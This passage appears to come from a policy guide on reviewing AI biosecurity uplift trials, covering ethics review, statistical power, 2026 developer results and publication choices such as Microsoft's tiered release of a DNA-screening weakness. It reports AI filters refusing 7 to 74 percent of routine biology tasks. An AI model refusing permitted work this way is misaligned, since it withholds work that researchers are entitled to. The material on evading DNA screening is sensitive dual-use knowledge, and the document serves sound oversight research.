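The IRB still has to check, among other things, that volunteers can leave without penalty and know how confidential their records are. Its requirements can conflict with dual-use review, because the Common Rule requires researchers to explain the purpose of a study to volunteers, while a dual-use reviewer might prefer them not to know what dangerous work the tasks stand for. The volunteers' right to an explanation should come first, and researchers can say that a study concerns the misuse of biology without describing how the steps fit together. IRBs also have to keep study proposals for at least three years after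 the research ends and let federal officials inspect and copy them, so a team shouldn't attach its answer key to the application.

Adding a separate dual-use check is legally simple. Under the Common Rule, an institution's officials may review and reject a study that the IRB has approved. SACHRP also recommends that IRBs rely on other expert bodies where these exist, as they already do for radiation and biosafety.

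### The decision and the tasks

A protocol review should start with the question the evaluation is meant to answer and the decision that depends on the answer. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to justify much risk, whereas a reviewer can judge whether an evaluation could answer a specific question such as "Should the developer keep its classifier on for questions about laboratory methods?" If the developer would do the same thing whatever the result, the team shouldn't run the evaluation.

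The decision also determines which study design is good enough. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on computer tasks, but Hong and colleagues found no clear gain in laboratory work. A question set therefore can't replace a laboratory trial if the decision is about laboratory work. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing the two kinds of estimate directly. They want evaluators to measure AI's effects on finding information, planning, troubleshooting, hands-on work and recovery from failure separately, and to report results for each type of user. A team that only needs to know about planning can leave out the hands-on work, which avoids training participants in laboratory skills.

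A reviewer can next look at the proxy tasks. Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether AI would help a novice make a virus from its genetic sequence. They divided the work into five tasks, from measuring liquids accurately to producing a virus of a type that gene therapists use as a carrier, and participants never had to join the steps into one workflow. The team provided the laboratory and materials, so participants didn't practise acquiring them. These choices made the trial safer and less like a real attack. Participants also received goals without written methods, which made the test harder and left no manual for anyone to pass on. For each realistic detail in a protocol, a reviewer can ask whether the answer depends on it.

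Any material given to participants needs the same scrutiny. For one difficult task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper describing the method behind it. The AI group did no better than the control group, and the researchers suspect that this was because the task tested reading instead of searching. If so, providing the most useful source made the evaluation less informative. Whether every participant needed to see that source is a separate question.

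### The participants and the model

Hong and colleagues recruited through universities, social media and community events. Their listed eligibility criteria mostly concern age, availability, English and lack of laboratory experience, and none concerns motives. Not screening for motives may be reasonable. If one adult in 100,000 (an invented figure) would seriously consider using such skills to hurt people, the chance of finding at least one among 153 randomly chosen adults would be about 0.15 percent.

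But volunteers decide for themselves whether to apply, and if an advertisement that mentions weapons attracts such people a hundred times as often, the chance rises to about 14 percent. Halving the size of the trial would roughly halve either figure but also weaken the measurement. Neutral advertising and an identity check are probably a better use of the team's effort.

The reviewer needs to know which version of the model participants will use, where, and for how long. A version without classifiers makes sense if the decision is about what happens when safeguards fail or someone steals the model. If the question is about the ordinary product, participants should use that. Hong and colleagues limited exposure by letting volunteers use the models only on the study's devices and during study hours.

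Safeguards can also distort a measurement. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of AI model and agent software on biology tasks. The refusal rate on routine tasks adapted from published research ranged from 7 to 74 percent, and most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had reasoned about the task. An uplift evaluation run through such a filter would partly measure the filter. A team that needs to avoid this should agree with the developer in advance on special access and its end date.

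### Custody, stopping and plans for the result

BioSecBench-Refusal measures refusals instead of uplift, but it is a good example of how to protect test material. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks, 46 of which conceal a hazard that an AI system should notice. The team published two example tasks and restricts access to the full set. This protects the hazardous tasks and makes it harder for a developer to make the scores meaningless by training a model on the test. However, outsiders can't easily check the tasks, and Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that a test of refusals has no single correct answer.

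In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found some of the public questions posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on one benchmark early. Its other tests were better protected. Each benchmark had a code name, and the researchers who collected the data couldn't see the answers to the unpublished ones.

The transcripts of an evaluation need the same protection as its tasks. Wintermute and colleagues ran each of the 16 combinations three times on all 107 tasks, and the software kept a complete transcript of each of the 5,136 runs. The tasks also passed through the systems of four AI companies, which receive whatever users send to the models they host. A protocol should specify whether the companies may keep the tasks or train on them. Sharing transcripts with other researchers creates more copies, which each receiving organisation has to guard and eventually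 delete.

Stopping rules in medical trials mainly protect the patients, but an uplift trial also needs one that protects everyone else. The team should pause the trial if a participant seeks help with something dangerous outside the approved tasks, or if a model offers hazardous information that the reviewers didn't expect. Someone has to read the chats to notice either event, but doing so can unblind the staff. In the Active Site trial, almost none of the staff knew which volunteers had AI, and they would have found out by reading the chats. A monitor outside the research team could read them and report only the hazards.

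The protocol should also specify which changes need new approval. On the second day of their trial, Hong and colleagues added an easier pass mark for the first task because so few people were succeeding. That change was harmless, but making a task more realistic halfway through would need a new review.

Before the first session, the team should write down what it will do if it finds a large effect, if it finds no clear effect, and if it has to stop early. The plan should cover who will be told first and on what terms the team can publish. If the team finds a large effect in an unreleased model, for instance, it should tell the developer before publishing. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began, and registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group, so they couldn't pick the most convenient analysis afterwards. An advisory board assessed the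 risks of publishing and authorised publication. A board that decides after seeing the results may be more willing to approve welcome findings than unwelcome ones. It would be better to commit to publication beforehand and leave the board to remove hazardous details.

### Who should do the reviewing

Reviewers should be independent of the developer. The Active Site trial's advisory board included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, but two of the trial's funders also had seats. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the models in the trial. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the trial's design. But the board authorises publication, so a seat on it still gives a funder some influence over what the public learns.

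The 2026 U.S. Government policy bars members of an institutional review entity from reviewing research in which they have a conflict of interest, and a funder's representative would struggle to meet that standard. Reviewers still need the developer's help, because its staff know which version of a model is running and what its safeguards do. The staff should answer the reviewers' questions and correct factual mistakes, but they shouldn't vote.

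### The verdict on Project C

Project C, the trial with untrained volunteers, should go ahead under certain conditions. It closely resembles the Active Site trial, which tested models from mid-2025. Developers have released more capable models since, so a new measurement could change decisions about safeguards. The company funding the trial should name those decisions before the reviewer looks at anything else.

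Most of the by-products would pass the harm test. If the tasks are ordinary laboratory exercises, volunteers in both groups will learn some of what a practical biology course teaches, and their chats will contain little that isn't in a textbook. The team should keep the tasks separate, as Active Site did, and supply the materials itself. Volunteers should use the model only on site, and their access should end with the last session. An outside monitor should read the chats during the trial. An IRB should protect the volunteers' interests and a biosafety committee should check the bench work, but neither can replace the dual-use reviewer.

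The company may want volunteers to use a version of its model without safeguards. The reviewer should agree only if the company needs to know what would happen if its safeguards failed. The company should also give up any right to block publication, since it would be tempted to use that right if the trial found a large effect.

If the sponsors ask for tasks that together form a complete route to something dangerous, the protocol should go to a full committee. The committee should probably refuse, because the trial would teach volunteers how the steps fit together, which Active Site's participants never had to learn.

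## How to read negative and incomplete results

If Project C finds no difference between volunteers with and without AI, the model may give no help, the trial may have had too few people to detect the help, or the volunteers may not have known how to get it. The company will want to say that its model is safe, but the result alone wouldn't show that. The table separates five kinds of result that are easy to confuse.

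| Result | What happened | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Well-powered null | The study found no significant effect and was large enough to find one that mattered | Any uplift is probably below a stated size, for this system, these users and these tasks |
| Inconclusive result | The data fit both no effect and an effect large enough to matter | Very large effects are unlikely, but the question is still open |
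| Under-elicited test | The system did worse than it would have done for a more skilled or persistent user | The system can do at least this much |
| Work stopped early | The study ended before it could answer its question | Only what had happened by then, plus whatever the reason for stopping reveals |
| Failed validation | A design model's predictions or designs did not hold up | The designs tested did not work in that test |

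A study has a *null result* when it finds no statistically significant effect. The study may be well powered or inconclusive, and a headline rarely shows which.

A negative attestation is the investigator's signed statement that a project is not covered, which is different from a negative result. Project C could have a valid negative attestation and later produce results showing a large uplift. If an institution files attestations and results together under "negative", someone may later mistake an attestation for a finding.

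### What the Active Site trial found

The Active Site trial is the best evidence so far on whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave 77 volunteers access to the internet and mid-2025 AI models, and gave another 76 access to the internet alone. The five tasks were measuring small volumes, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a volunteer completed the three middle tasks, which the researchers called the core sequence.

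Besides keeping the tasks separate, the team chose materials so that even a volunteer who succeeded at every task would have made nothing harmful. The human cells had tested negative for pathogens, neither the bacteria nor the virus causes disease, and the RNA was unrelated to the virus.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result for the core sequence is inconclusive because the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

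Other measures favoured AI. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. These findings need some caution because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and because people who stay to the end of a trial are not a random sample of those who started.

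After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, using data from the more informative tasks to support the estimates for the less informative ones. The model estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) It also directly estimated the effect on the whole core sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is well below the figure of nearly 3 obtained by multiplying together a factor of 1.42 for each of the three core tasks.

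Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but brought a modest benefit. The pooled data reasonably support a modest benefit. Ruling out a substantial increase goes a little too far, because an effect of 2 would be substantial and the trial did not exclude it.

### How often would the trial have noticed a doubling?

A study's *statistical power* is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 percent power. They assumed that 18.8 percent of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4 percent with it, so they needed about 75 people in each group. Experts and experienced forecasters, asked separately, predicted 12 and 27 percent. The tasks were much harder than anyone expected.

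Suppose that the true rates were 6 percent without AI and 12 percent with it, and that each group had 77 people. On average, between four and five people would finish without AI and about nine with it. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, even when the difference between them looks clear. The trial used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the one observed would occur if AI made no difference. The result counts as significant if that probability is below 5 percent.

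| People who finish without AI | Chance of that number | People with AI who must finish for significance | Chance that they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8 | 72% |
| 3 | 16% | 10 | 45% |
| 4 | 19% | 12 | 21% |
| 5 | 18% | 13 | 13% |
| 6 | 14% | 14 | 7% |

Multiplying the two chances in each row and adding the products for every possible number in the first column gives a power of about 26 percent, so the trial would have missed a true doubling roughly three times out of four. Hong and colleagues give a higher figure, 36 percent, for an effect of nearly the same size, but on either figure the trial was more likely to miss a doubling than to find it.

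A weak test should change a reader's mind only slightly. Someone who thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely, and who learned only that the result was not significant, should lower the chance of a doubling from 50 percent to about 43 percent. A null result from a trial with 90 percent power would lower it to about 10 percent. The actual counts give a little more information than "not significant", since the AI group finished slightly behind, but the cell culture results point the other way.

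A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 12 percent. Few sponsors could afford to run a trial that size in a laboratory for eight weeks. They can spend less by choosing tasks that about a fifth of people can finish unaided, or by measuring how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues recommend. Both options make the trial less like a real attack, so the sponsor gets a more precise answer to a slightly different question.

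### The studies of early 2024

People still cite two older studies as evidence that AI gives attackers no real help. In one, RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with an AI model as well. RAND used models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (P = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). This P value means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time, not that there is a 64 percent chance that AI makes no difference.

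RAND had only fifteen teams. Even if it had split them evenly, it would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was very large, about one and a half standard deviations. An effect that size means that the average plan made with AI is better than about 93 percent of the plans made without it.

OpenAI's study tested GPT-4 with 100 participants. Chan and colleagues summarise the result as at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy over internet access. With 50 people in each group, such a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of just over half a standard deviation. This makes it far more sensitive than RAND's study, but it could still miss a smaller effect, which could matter if many people had access to the model.

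Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, criticise RAND's small numbers. They also say that OpenAI relied on qualitative judgements, with no control group and no threshold fixed in advance. The control-group complaint doesn't fit the study that Chan and colleagues describe, which compared GPT-4 with the internet. The missing threshold is a better objection, because nobody can say whether a "mild" gain is acceptable without a limit set beforehand.

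Studies that measure many outcomes are also more likely to miss a real effect on any one of them, because researchers usually demand stronger evidence for each outcome to avoid false positives. With ten outcomes, the standard correction lowers the significance threshold from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, which cuts a study's power on each outcome from 80 percent to about 50 percent. This correction suits drug trials, where the worst mistake is usually to approve a drug that doesn't work, better than uplift studies, where missing a real effect is the worse mistake.

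Both studies are best treated as history, mainly because the models they tested are old. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8 percent and virologists scored 22.1 percent in their own areas. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam scored 52 percent on the text-only questions in a newer version of the test, where experts scored 21.1 percent. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but anyone can download Beam, and an attacker choosing an assistant today has no reason to pick a model from 2023.

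The Active Site result is becoming outdated too. Its volunteers struggled with DNA assembly partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which newer models may get right. People are also getting better at using AI. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

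### Tests that do not bring out a system's full ability

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a system to perform as well as it can. Poor elicitation makes a capable system look weak. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is often the quickest way to ask what went wrong. Poor elicitation could therefore explain the weak result, but the trial offers little direct support for this, because people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture.

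The evidence is clearer for tests without human participants, because evaluators can let the system try again. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) asked nine models to modify ordinary laboratory procedures and found that repeated attempts recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the credit the models missed on their first attempt. A model that scored 50 percent on one attempt would reach 60 to 70 percent. On one of Reflection AI's biology tasks for AI agents, Beam averaged 27.9 percent per attempt, but 51.6 percent when only the best of three attempts counted. The higher figure matters most for users who can recognise the best answer. Novices often can't, so the average for a single attempt may be a fairer measure of what they would get.

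Evaluators can also give a system too little time or computing power. Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.1 model on a design task with a limit of one million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources. It asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with a higher token limit. Any reviewer would be right to ask for this, because if the score is still rising at the limit, the test has not found the best the system can do.

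### Work that stopped early

A study can stop early because the money runs out, because a new model makes the old one irrelevant, or because someone sees a danger. In the last case, the lack of a final result may be alarming. The 2026 policy requires a team to halt when its project starts to look like potential DGOF research, and a team that halts for this reason has learned something important even without completing an analysis. Before looking at the data, the reviewer should therefore ask why the work stopped. A sponsor that ends a trial when the early figures look reassuring has produced very weak evidence, because early figures fluctuate and the sponsor chose when to stop.

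Individual dropouts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In the Active Site trial, 25 people left or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as not completing the tasks. This is a standard and cautious choice in a treatment trial because it avoids exaggerating the benefit, but in an uplift trial it can understate the danger. A reviewer can check by how much by assuming that all 13 dropouts in the AI group would have finished the core sequence, which would raise that group's rate from 5.2 percent to 22 percent. The higher figure is very unlikely, since few of those who stayed finished the sequence, but it is the upper limit on what the rate could have been without dropouts.

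Excluding unfinished attempts can inflate the success rate. On another agent task, Reflection AI left out two of Beam's 30 attempts because they ran out of time, and reported a success rate of 82.1 percent (23 of 28). Counting them as failures gives 76.7 percent. The choice makes little difference here, but it would matter if a third of the attempts had timed out.

### When a design model fails validation

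A failed design is poor evidence about the model that produced it. If a laboratory tests 30 of a model's designs and none works, the model's true hit rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. As a rule of thumb, when none of *n* designs works, the upper limit on the hit rate is about 3/*n*. In the detergent example, the best public tool found a working enzyme once in 60 tries, so 30 failures are compatible with a model several times better than that tool. The laboratory would need about 180 failures in a row to show that the model was no better.

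A laboratory can test 180 designs for a harmless enzyme, though the work is tedious, but a reviewer assessing a dangerous property will usually have only a few failures on a proxy task. The laboratory should also test a design that it already knows works. If that design fails too, the experiment is at fault, and the reviewer can't conclude anything about the model from its failures.

A model can also fail one test and pass another. Chan and colleagues report that genetic sequences from Evo 2 often lack the large-scale organisation of natural genomes. Yet researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. A reviewer who had read only the first result might have concluded that the model couldn't design a working genome.

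A negative result from Project A would be more useful. Its team plans to compare the model with two simple alternatives on withheld measurements. If the model clearly does worse than both on many of these measurements, the reviewer can close the case, because an attacker would do better with the alternatives. That decision would no longer hold if the team retrained the model on new data. Failed designs can also be useful training data, which affects what the team should publish.

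### What developers reported in 2026

Trials with human participants are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one among seven leading developers. In that trial, run by Anthropic, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Several developers have since reported more trials, mostly on written plans. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published, though Reflection AI says it has begun work on some.

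Reflection AI's written trial shows how easily an inconclusive result can be reported as a null result. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, mostly because one person with Kimi K3 scored 56. Reflection AI acknowledged that the sample was small and the difference was not significant, but still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift".

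The trial couldn't show whether AI helps novices, because no group worked without it. It could only compare the two models with each other. The trial was also too small to establish how often a novice would succeed. One of the ten people with Beam scored above zero, so the true share among similar people could be as high as 39 percent. A fair conclusion would be that most novices in the trial made no measurable progress in five hours with either model.

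Amazon's study is much stronger. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts, who wrote attack plans in four fields with or without a pre-release AI model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The researchers had decided in advance that material uplift meant a statistically significant gain of at least 10 percent of the grading scale, both in writing a plan from scratch and in improving an existing one. They found material uplift for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

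The biological finding comes closest to a well-powered null result, with 49 people planning with AI from the start and 90 without it. But a gain counted only if it passed every part of the test. If a real effect had an 80 percent chance of showing up in each of the two comparisons, and these were independent, it would show up in both only 64 percent of the time. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the uplift was below 10 percent of the scale. To show that, the whole confidence interval would have to lie below 10 percent.

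After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and filters, tested it again and found that it no longer crossed the thresholds. This was a good use of an evaluation, but the second result partly reflects the safeguards, so it is valid only while they remain effective.

Anthropic reports its findings in *system cards*, which accompany each new model. In a test of Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise planned a catastrophic scenario. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the card, nobody produced a plan that the graders considered both greatly improved by the model and credibly executable. That result does not rule out plans that the model greatly improved but that would still have failed.

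By June, Anthropic was less sure. Its *Claude Fable 5* card treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. The card finds that the model does not cross the threshold for novel ones, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic says the smaller Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but describes this finding as uncertain.

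Some conclusions depend on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't go beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison avoids a great deal of testing, but its reliability depends on how well the stronger model was assessed. Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross the threshold for novel weapons, but noted that the judgement may have depended on fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any independent check.

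### Who has to prove what

Most of these studies leave a wide range of possible effects, so the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. One view is that safeguards need evidence of harm to justify them because they restrict legitimate users. BioSecBench-Refusal shows that this restriction does occur, since it found refusals of routine biology tasks. On this view, a developer that looks for uplift and finds none should relax the restrictions.

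Reflection AI takes a version of this position. It asks whether Beam adds to the risk from comparable open models, finds that any increase is immaterial, and treats the 20-person trial as only part of the evidence. The comparison supports its decision better than the trial does, because an attacker who couldn't get Beam could download Kimi K3. But, as with design models, comparing each release only with its latest rival can hide a steady rise in risk.

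The opposite view is that a developer must first establish an upper limit on the risk. Anthropic followed this view when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. The company had not shown that the model helped people make weapons, but could no longer confidently rule this out.

Incentives favour keeping safeguards until someone has bounded the risk. If "no uplift shown" is enough to relax them, the easiest way to get that result is to run a tiny trial, and a developer has a reason not to run a better one. If the safeguards stay while the risk is uncertain, the developer has a reason to reduce that uncertainty. The restrictions need not be permanent, because the developer only has to show that the uplift is below a stated level, which a large enough trial can do. It does not have to prove that the model gives no help at all, which would be impossible.

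Independent reviewers can help by judging the argument separately from the risk. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. A reviewer can reach that conclusion without believing that the risk is high. This distinction matters more now that developers are relying less on fixed thresholds. According to *Section 2*, another part of the Mythos Preview summary, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk assessments, which are harder for outsiders to check.

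The amount of evidence required for a decision should depend on whether the decision can be undone. Moderate evidence is enough for a company to relax a filter on a model it hosts, because it can watch what happens and restore the filter the next day. Published weights can't be recalled, so a company should have to bound the risk before releasing them, including the risk from users who remove the safeguards.

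### When a result closes a review, and when it expires

Before a study starts, the team and the reviewer should write down the smallest uplift that would change the decision. The result is enough to close the review if the whole confidence interval lies below that figure, the testers gave the system a fair chance to show its ability, and the users and tasks in the study match those the decision is about.

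If the interval includes the figure, the reviewer should ask for a larger test, or for a better one if elicitation was the weakness. The developer should keep existing safeguards in place until that test is done. The reviewer can skip the larger test and record the question as open if the developer would keep its safeguards whatever the result, or if the model will be obsolete before the test ends.

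A result expires when any of these things happens:

- a new model scores clearly higher on a test that the reviewer and the team agreed beforehand;
- someone connects the model to tools or software that make it more capable;
- the safeguards in the study no longer apply;
- an earlier result on which it relies expires;
- six months pass, for a general-purpose AI system.

The six-month limit is a judgement, since nobody has established the right period. The Active Site trial appeared almost exactly six months after its last session, so under this limit its findings would have been too old to justify a decision about a current model almost as soon as they were published. They would still be useful for describing mid-2025 models and designing the next trial. Even when new, the findings would have justified closing a review only if the smallest effect that mattered was about a tripling. If a doubling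 mattered, a larger test would have been needed, because the interval's upper limit was 2.62.

Suppose the company in Project C decides to keep its strictest filter if AI doubles the share of people who finish the tasks. It chooses tasks that a fifth of people can finish unaided and recruits 75 people for each group. If 15 people finish in each group, the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 1.9. That just excludes a doubling, so the company can close the review for this model. If 18 people finish with AI and 15 without it, the difference is still far from significant, but the upper limit rises to 2.2. The company would then have to keep the filter or pay for a larger trial.

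## What to publish, share or withhold

When Project C ends, the team will have a result, a set of tasks and a large collection of chats between volunteers and an AI model. Because each carries a different risk, the team could publish the result, keep the tasks for the next trial and put the chats in secure storage. Teams should decide item by item, since they usually have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

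### Six options

| Option | When it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The work adds little to what the public already has, or many scattered people need it to protect themselves | Nobody can take it back |
| Omitted detail | The team can remove the dangerous part and leave something useful | Readers work out or look up what is missing |
| Delay | Someone will use the time to fix the problem | Another group publishes first, or nobody starts on a fix |
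| Managed access | There are few enough legitimate users to vet, and someone pays for the vetting | A user leaks a copy |
| Private notice | A small number of known people can fix the problem | They ignore the warning, or it leaks |
| No release | The harm would be severe, nobody can fix the problem, and few people would benefit | Defenders never learn of the danger |

Anthony Gitter told the National Academies workshop that scientists should share their work openly by default and control access only when there is a very specific need. Michael Imperiale questioned that default, because dangerous work is cheaper than it was decades ago and many more people can do it. Gitter's default still suits most computational biology, because few projects are dangerous. A team that is unsure can start with limited access and widen it later, as some participants suggested.

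The NSABB initially recommended leaving details out of the H5N1 papers. Omitting a detail protects it only if readers can't work it out from the rest of the paper, so a reviewer should try to reconstruct it from what remains.

The value of delaying publication depends on what people do with the time. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that another group publishes the same weakness. The chance that this happens within ten months is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The delay is still worthwhile if engineers need ten months to repair the weakness, because publishing immediately would leave it exposed the whole time. If nobody is working on a repair, the delay mostly slows down other researchers.

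With managed access, the number of users matters most when they receive the code and weights. If each user has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 20 users and 63 percent with 200. Keeping the model on the developer's computers avoids this problem and lets the developer cut off anyone who misuses it. But the computers and the vetting cost money. Jamie Yassif said that academics and small start-ups can't afford this and that government funders should support it. Valda Vinson suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the access rules, which could stop vetting from favouring well-known institutions.

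### How Microsoft and Twist handled a weakness in DNA screening

A study of the software that checks DNA orders combined private notice, delayed publication, omitted detail and managed access. It began in late 2023, when Microsoft researchers were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that AI tools could redesign some proteins of concern so that some screening systems missed them. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on the website of Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, lists a first technical report dated 27 October 2023. Microsoft kept the project confidential for about two years.

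Before telling the public about the problem, the researchers worked with people who could fix it. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work on a software patch, which the team distributed to DNA manufacturers around the world. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from two manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Notifying manufacturers privately was practical because the industry's main consortium has just over 40 members.

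The journal *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since he and his colleagues wanted to prevent hostile readers from reproducing the designs. They solved the problem by publishing the paper openly and restricting access to its data and software. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), decides person by person who gets access. Horvitz gave the non-profit an endowment for this work. The paper appeared on 2 October 2025 and was the first for which *Science* had used tiered access.

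IBBIS understands the data well, partly because one of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, is an author of the paper. But an author may be reluctant to give data to a critic looking for mistakes, so a rejected applicant should be able to appeal to someone outside the project.

James Diggans of Twist described to the National Academies workshop how a report on the same work was reviewed. The most cautious reviewer could in effect decide what the public read. Adding reviewers makes this worse. If five reviewers each independently object to 10 percent of a paper's passages, and any objection removes a passage, the paper loses about 41 percent of them.

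Diggans wanted shared categories of information hazard, so that reviewers don't "talk past each other". Twist had started with a standard framework for software vulnerabilities, but it didn't fully capture the risks of biological tools. Until there is a better framework, the person running a review can ask each objector to identify the passage, the kind of reader it would help and the work it would save that reader. An objector who can answer may be right even if everyone else disagrees, but one who can't shouldn't have a veto, because removing detail from a paper also holds back people who develop countermeasures.

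### Practice at journals and preprint servers

*Science* negotiated a special arrangement for one paper, while the American Society for Microbiology has a standing Responsible Publications Committee, which asks experts from different fields to discuss papers that raise dual-use concerns. The committee has requested changes but has never rejected a paper over safety or security. The lack of rejections could mean that dangerous papers are rare, that authors accept the changes, or that the most worrying papers go elsewhere.

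Preprint servers have much less time to check papers because they post them before peer review. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the National Academies workshop that bioRxiv, for biology, and medRxiv, for medicine, screen submissions for dangerous material and escalate the riskier ones for further review. He said the servers need more resources and "a process for knowing what is something we should worry about".

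arXiv, the server where much AI research first appears, doesn't seem to have published a similar procedure for weapons-related papers. Its volunteer moderators mainly check that submissions are scholarly and in the right subject area. A team with a misuse model or an uplift evaluation is more likely to post it there than to send it to a microbiology journal, so these papers may get the least scrutiny. Closer checking would be expensive. Fifteen minutes on each of about 20,000 papers a month would occupy some 30 people full time. The data repository Dryad does have curators check every submission, and they refer authors of unsuitable datasets to repositories with controlled access.

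Software could do a first check of papers for dual-use content. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried this on 52,713 papers posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for agents, techniques and policy terms from official oversight documents, which left 2,361 papers. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 indicators of dual-use content. The researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on at least one indicator.

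The flagged papers are 23.2 percent of a sample that a keyword search had already selected, so that rate doesn't apply to biology preprints in general. If the rest of the 2,361 were similar, flagged papers would make up about 1 percent of all the preprints (0.232 × 2,361 / 52,713). A flagged paper isn't necessarily dangerous. The researchers didn't look at full methods or have experts check the flags on a large scale, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure whether anyone could use the information.

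The scores are also unreliable. GPT-4.1's repeated scores fell short of the usual standard of agreement for firm conclusions on all 17 indicators. The average score for the selected papers was 1.16 with GPT-4.1 but only 0.19 with a second model, so using a different model could have changed the number of flags considerably. Some labels are also inconsistent, such as those for an indicator called "altered host range" in one place and "enhanced transmissibility", a different property, in another.

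The method separated the selected papers from randomly chosen ones, which scored close to zero. It could therefore help a preprint server decide which papers a person should read first. The server should keep the scores private, because a public list of flagged papers would save an attacker some searching. Sharma and colleagues also suggest having authors declare dual-use content in structured checkboxes. This would take little effort, and it would suit computational papers if the checkboxes covered models and attack plans as well as microbes.

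### What an attacker can learn from failures

Failed work is often safe to publish. A null result from an uplift trial can correct exaggerated fears, and a report of a failed experiment can spare other laboratories from repeating something risky. But a list of failures can also help someone trying to develop a weapon avoid dead ends.

Suppose there are ten approaches to a problem and exactly one works. A searcher who tries them in random order is equally likely to succeed on any try from the first to the tenth, so finding the one that works takes an average of (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10, or 5.5, tries. The table shows how different publications change that average.

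| What a paper reveals | Expected tries | Tries saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 0 |
| That eight approaches failed, without naming them | 5.5 | 0 |
| The names of four approaches that failed | 3.5 | 2 |
| The names of eight approaches that failed | 1.5 | 4 |
| The name of the approach that works | 1 | 4.5 |

Naming the eight failures saves the searcher almost nine tenths as much work as naming the success, so a committee that withheld the success but released the failures would protect very little.
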